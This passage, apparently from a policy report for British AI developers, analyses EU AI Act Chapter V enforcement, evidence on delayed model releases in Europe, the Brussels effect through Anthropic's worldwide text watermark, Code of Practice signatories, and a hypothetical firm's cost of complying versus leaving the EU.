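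For a company that depends on European revenue, a withdrawal order is probably a greater threat than the fine. Enforcing it doesn't require collecting money, and a provider that kept selling would be openly defying a published decision. Large European customers would be reluctant to keep buying. Chapter V doesn't punish customers for using a non-compliant model, but those that build products on it need its documentation for their own compliance, and some will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027. Regulators have penalised a foreign company's customers before, as when Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview.

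Regulators can also act through app stores, because Apple and Google have European subsidiaries to protect. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner decided that the Chinese company DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the commissioner reported its app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to review the report, but they could decide whether to remove the app.

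The AI Office could try the same with Larkfield's chatbot app, or with a Hugging Face page that still offered a model after a withdrawal order. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information about a product or service that breaks EU law. The argument is therefore reasonable, but no court has tested it on model weights.

The Commission has less leverage through cloud hosts. It accepts that Chapter V duties fall on the provider, and Article 93 gives it no power to order a host to switch a model off. A host may act anyway, since its contracts usually forbid unlawful use and it has its own business in Europe. If Larkfield runs its model on its own servers in London, there is no host to approach. The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. Where it supervises Larkfield's chatbot as well as the model, EU market surveillance law may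 let it order that access to the chatbot's website be restricted, but only if there is a serious risk and nothing else would work.

Enforcement is least effective against a British company that gives its model weights away, earns nothing in the EU and has no plans to do business there. The Commission could fine the company and ask Hugging Face to take down the model's page, but existing copies would remain, and the fine would probably go unpaid unless the company later wanted to enter the EU market.

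## What companies have done when releasing models in Europe

Data protection law has so far kept more AI models out of Europe than the AI Act has. This is the main finding of *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. The study covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

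### How often companies held models back

The four companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases (11%) in the EU and about 26 (7%) in the UK. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes were examined, so a model delayed or withheld in both places seems to be counted twice.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three fit neither group. GovAI calls these judgements tentative, and 56 may be too high, because companies seldom publish all their reasons and it is more comfortable to blame a regulator than to admit that a product needs more work. Even if GovAI misjudged a quarter of the 56, regulation would still be the main cause in 42 cases.

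Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Meta's Llama licence, for example, excluded Europeans from the models that accept images but not from the text-only ones. Meta held back a larger share of its releases than the other companies did, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

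Britain kept the EU's data protection rules almost unchanged after Brexit, so differences in the rules don't explain the gap between 11% and 7%. The paper suggests that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. Meta's experience fits this explanation. In June 2024 it paused plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts from Britain and the EU after regulators objected. It resumed in Britain that September, but not in the EU until the following spring.

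The best-known delay affected Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Europeans waited 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app, at a time when it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. British users have never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The delay affected only the app, since European developers could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans. If Chapter V had applied then, Anthropic could not have avoided it by holding back the app, because API access alone places a model on the market.

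Under data protection law, by contrast, it can matter a great deal whether a company offers its model through an app or an API. A company that runs a consumer app is directly responsible for what it does with its users' conversations. When another business builds on the company's API, that business usually takes on much of the responsibility for its own customers' conversations.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute) quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, who names the GDPR as the primary regulation behind the delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also attributes the delays to the GDPR rather than the AI Act. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases. This is a fair account of the past, but the study had little chance of finding otherwise, because Chapter V of the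 Act applied during only ten of the 96 months studied, and the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, after the data end. British developers can therefore infer little from the finding about how companies will behave now that fines are possible.

In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This is limited evidence that they don't fear Chapter V enough to keep models out of the EU, because they knew the fines were coming and some might have started doing so by then. Delayed and withheld releases have also become less common over the longer term, which the paper attributes to companies becoming more commercial and regulators clarifying the rules.

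Developers released some 2026 models, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, only to selected organisations. US export controls then made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Mythos and its widely available model Fable. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. The White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI supports that view.

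A third EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has kept an AI product off European phones. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple said in June it had no date for bringing its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Act, which stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services, and said EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made. This is Apple's account, and the dispute has little relevance for a British developer that doesn't own a dominant platform.

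All four companies in the study are large and American, with many European customers and enough money for lawyers. Google DeepMind appears only as part of Google. The study can't show what a smaller British company would do, and such a company has more reason to stay out of the European market.

### The Brussels effect

A company that stays in the EU must also decide whether to follow EU rules elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through the market, without a treaty or foreign legislation. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. It distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad by choice, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

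One account of the de facto effect describes two decisions. A company first chooses whether to remain in the EU. If it stays, it chooses between offering one EU-compliant product everywhere and making a separate version for the EU. The second choice should depend on whether extending EU rules to other customers costs more than maintaining two versions, since the company must pay the fixed cost of compliance either way.

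Suppose a company has built a safeguard for its European users. Running it for everyone else would cost €200,000 a year, and maintaining a second version without it would cost €500,000, so the company should use the safeguard everywhere. But if customers outside the EU dislike it enough to reduce profit by €400,000, using it everywhere costs €600,000, and maintaining two versions is cheaper.

Siegmann and Anderljung build on Bradford's conditions and arrive at five factors that make a worldwide change more likely:

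- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
- Buyers and sellers don't leave or cut back much in response.
- Separate versions are expensive.

For AI models, the last factor may be the strongest. If a rule requires a change early in development, a company that wants two versions has to split development at that point and maintain both from then on. The paper calls this "early forking". For example, if a copyright policy removes works from the training data, a company that wanted to include them for its British customers would have to train a second model.

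Other parts of Chapter V are easy to confine to Europe. Appointing an authorised representative in the EU and notifying the Commission change nothing for UK users. People in the UK can read the public training summary, but by publishing it the company does no more than EU law requires.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* similarly distinguishes between a law that affects AI systems around the world and one that has a Brussels effect in the strict sense, where EU rules become worldwide standards because of the appeal of the EU's consumer market. The American think tank expected the Act to have considerable global influence but only a limited Brussels effect.

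Four years on, Slaughter and May call the evidence mixed. South Korea has passed a law that sorts AI uses by risk, as the Act does, and Brazil has proposed one. Some US states have rules on labelling AI content. The UK, China and the US federal government have preferred a lighter approach. Slaughter and May's most significant example from a company is Anthropic's text watermark.

### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

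The watermarking requirement comes from Article 50(2) of the Act, not Chapter V. It requires providers of AI systems to mark generated content so that software can detect it, and it took effect on 2 August 2026. It is the clearest test so far of whether an AI company will apply an EU rule only in the EU.

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time. When several options would work equally well, it normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company instead calculates this number from a secret key and the previous few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it and estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It works poorly on short passages and on code because they offer few such choices.

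Anthropic applies the marks to output from new models "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", including through its API. Users in the UK therefore get watermarked text, although no British law requires it.

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that the transparency rules would have a very weak effect worldwide, because a company could comply with a surface change for European users, such as a notice at the start of a chat. That was a reasonable guess about notices, but a text watermark turned out to be harder to restrict to one region. Anthropic says it uses its watermark globally because it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", though it is still evaluating other approaches.

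Slaughter and May suggest instead that Anthropic may have been trying to manage its computing resources more than to follow EU standards. Each regional version of a model needs its own chips, and some will stand idle while others are overloaded. If so, the watermark was a matter of convenience rather than a sign that the EU's standards are attractive.

The two explanations overlap, because the cost of maintaining separate versions is one of Siegmann and Anderljung's five factors. A company that applies an EU rule worldwide to save on computing is therefore a clear example of the de facto effect, whether or not it approves of the rule.

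Computing may not be the real obstacle. Anthropic's method changes how the software picks each word, not the model's weights, so in principle the same model could run with the watermark on for Europe and off elsewhere. The harder problem may be deciding when to switch it off. A request from a server in Manchester can produce text for a reader in Madrid, and the Act covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Anthropic hasn't said which difficulty it means. In this case, the Brussels effect would end if Anthropic found a reliable way to limit the watermark to Europe and stopped marking text elsewhere.

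American law might also have played a part. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that a very similar Californian act took effect on the same day. As passed, that act covers images, video and audio but not plain text, so it could help explain the signed labels that Anthropic attaches to image files, but not its text watermark, for which the company cites only the EU.

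Not all users outside Europe have welcomed the change. Slaughter and May describe anger among developers that the technique can affect wording, and concern that text a person wrote and Claude only corrected could look machine-made. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that this could happen to proofread and translated text. The company has since said that light corrections usually contain too little of Claude's own text for the watermark to be detected. One developer has released a tool that he says removes the watermark.

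As in the earlier example, profit lost to these complaints could make two versions cheaper than one. The loss is probably small while competitors also add watermarks, because an annoyed customer who leaves Claude may find a watermark elsewhere too. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations have signed the voluntary code on marking content, which is separate from the Code of Practice for models. Anthropic says other major developers have signed the content-marking code and will add their own watermarks. Siegmann and Anderljung describe an earlier case of competitors doing the same thing, when Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide.

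A British developer might choose differently from Anthropic. If 90% of its customers were in the UK, a worldwide watermark would inconvenience nine customers for every one covered by EU law, so a separate European version might be worthwhile. But if the developer rents its model from a company like Anthropic, the output may already be watermarked.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most of the largest developers signed the whole Code of Practice for general-purpose models, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

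Kroet reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI. Three of the 21 (AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA) joined after the first list, so eight of the original signatories are no longer listed. Those eight were small companies, and none was a major model developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remain on the list.

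No well-known British-owned developer is on the list of signatories. The list doesn't give nationalities, and a couple of the smaller companies, such as Open Hippo, are so obscure that their nationality is uncertain. Google has the strongest British connection of the signatories, through Google DeepMind. It signed the whole Code despite its reservations about copyright and trade secrets.

Stability AI has not signed. It has less to gain than Google, because none of its known models needs the long safety chapter.

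Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, the most demanding of the three. It criticised the copyright provisions at the time as overreach. Because xAI did not sign the shorter transparency and copyright chapters, the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance in those areas by "alternative adequate means". Companies can sign chapters separately, so a British developer that objects only to the copyright chapter could sign the other two.

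Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back European businesses that build on advanced models. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act.

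Slaughter and May share his view that the Code goes beyond the Act. But Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, and has to persuade the AI Office that it complies without the help of the shared template. It also has no seat on the signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the Code.

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gave companies a practical reason to sign by promising to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which would make its demands more predictable. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in Article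 101, which requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when setting the amount.

The first months of enforcement offer little evidence that signing the code of practice reduces scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and they are the two companies the Commission was preparing to investigate in December. Their safety incidents prompted this, but signing did not prevent it. For a British company with no such incidents, the main benefit of signing is probably a ready-made list of what to document.

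### A worked choice for a British company

Suppose Larkfield, the invented London company, has grown to a turnover of €200 million. It earns €10 million of that in the EU, where its margin before any compliance costs is €4 million. Its model has no systemic risk, and meeting the Chapter V duties would cost €1.5 million in the first year. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover, which is €6 million.

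If Larkfield complies, it keeps €4 million less €1.5 million, or €2.5 million. If it leaves the EU, it earns nothing there and owes nothing, provided it excludes the EU clearly enough. If it sells without complying, its expected profit in millions of euros is:

4 − (chance of the maximum fine × 15) − (chance of losing the EU margin × 4)

Larkfield could lose the margin if the Commission ordered it to withdraw the model. The result depends almost entirely on how likely enforcement is.

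| Choice | Strong enforcement (20% fine, 30% lost margin) | Weak enforcement (2% fine, 5% lost margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | €2.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Leave the EU | €0 | €0 |
| Sell without complying | −€0.2 million | €3.5 million |

With strong enforcement, Larkfield's expected losses are €3 million from the fine and €1.2 million in margin, which together exceed what it earns in Europe. With weak enforcement, these fall to €300,000 and €200,000, and Larkfield can expect to earn €1 million more by breaking the law than by obeying it. It can expect to earn the same either way when the expected losses equal the €1.5 million cost of compliance, for example with a 6% chance of the fine and a 15% chance of losing the margin.

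The percentages are invented, since there have been no fines so far from which to estimate real ones. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The groups also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. For now, the weak column is probably closer to Larkfield's position.

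Some companies seem to be selling models in Europe without fully complying with the Act, whether or not they have calculated the risk. In August, AIAL assessed 39 public training summaries and counted another 20 as missing, about a third of the total. Some of those 20 may have been published, because the summaries AIAL did find were very hard to locate. A missing summary is the easiest breach for the AI Office to notice, and the Commission's August letters went to companies that hadn't published one. Larkfield could lower its risk considerably by publishing its summary, but it would still be breaking the law if it didn't meet the Act's other requirements.

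A real fine would probably be smaller than the maximum and hard to collect in Britain, so the maximum overstates the risk. If Larkfield expected to pay €3 million instead of €15 million, selling without complying would earn €2.2 million even in the strong column, slightly less than complying would earn. Most of the remaining risk comes from losing access to the market.

Leaving the EU market can make more financial sense than complying when a company's European sales are small. Much of the compliance cost is the same however many European customers Larkfield has. At a 40% margin, it needs about €3.75 million of EU sales to cover a compliance cost of €1.5 million, and below that it would do better to leave. If its model had systemic risk, outside testing and tighter security could push the cost above €4 million, and leaving would be the better choice even at its present sales. A group with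 tens of billions of euros in European revenue doesn't face this problem, which is one reason the behaviour of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor guide to Larkfield's.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected smaller companies to respond more strongly to the cost of EU rules, and thought some would launch elsewhere first. Larkfield could also launch elsewhere first. Waiting a year would cost it €2.5 million in lost profit, but it could learn how strictly the Commission enforces the rules and whether European demand is growing.

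The calculation also leaves out Larkfield's customers, who may matter more than the Commission. Companies that build on its model need its documentation for their own compliance. If customers who account for just over a quarter of its EU margin refused to buy without the documents, Larkfield would do better to comply even if enforcement were weak. A large German bank's purchasing department could bring this about without any action by officials.

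Investors would also look at the breach. Before an acquisition, a buyer would ask about Chapter V and either lower its offer or insist that Larkfield fix the problem first. Larkfield could also lose business in Britain, where it earns far more than in the EU, if a decision against it were published.

Finally, the table covers only one year. If €1 million of the compliance cost is for setting up records and procedures, Larkfield pays only €500,000 in the second year and earns €3.5 million, the same as it would earn by breaking the law under weak enforcement.
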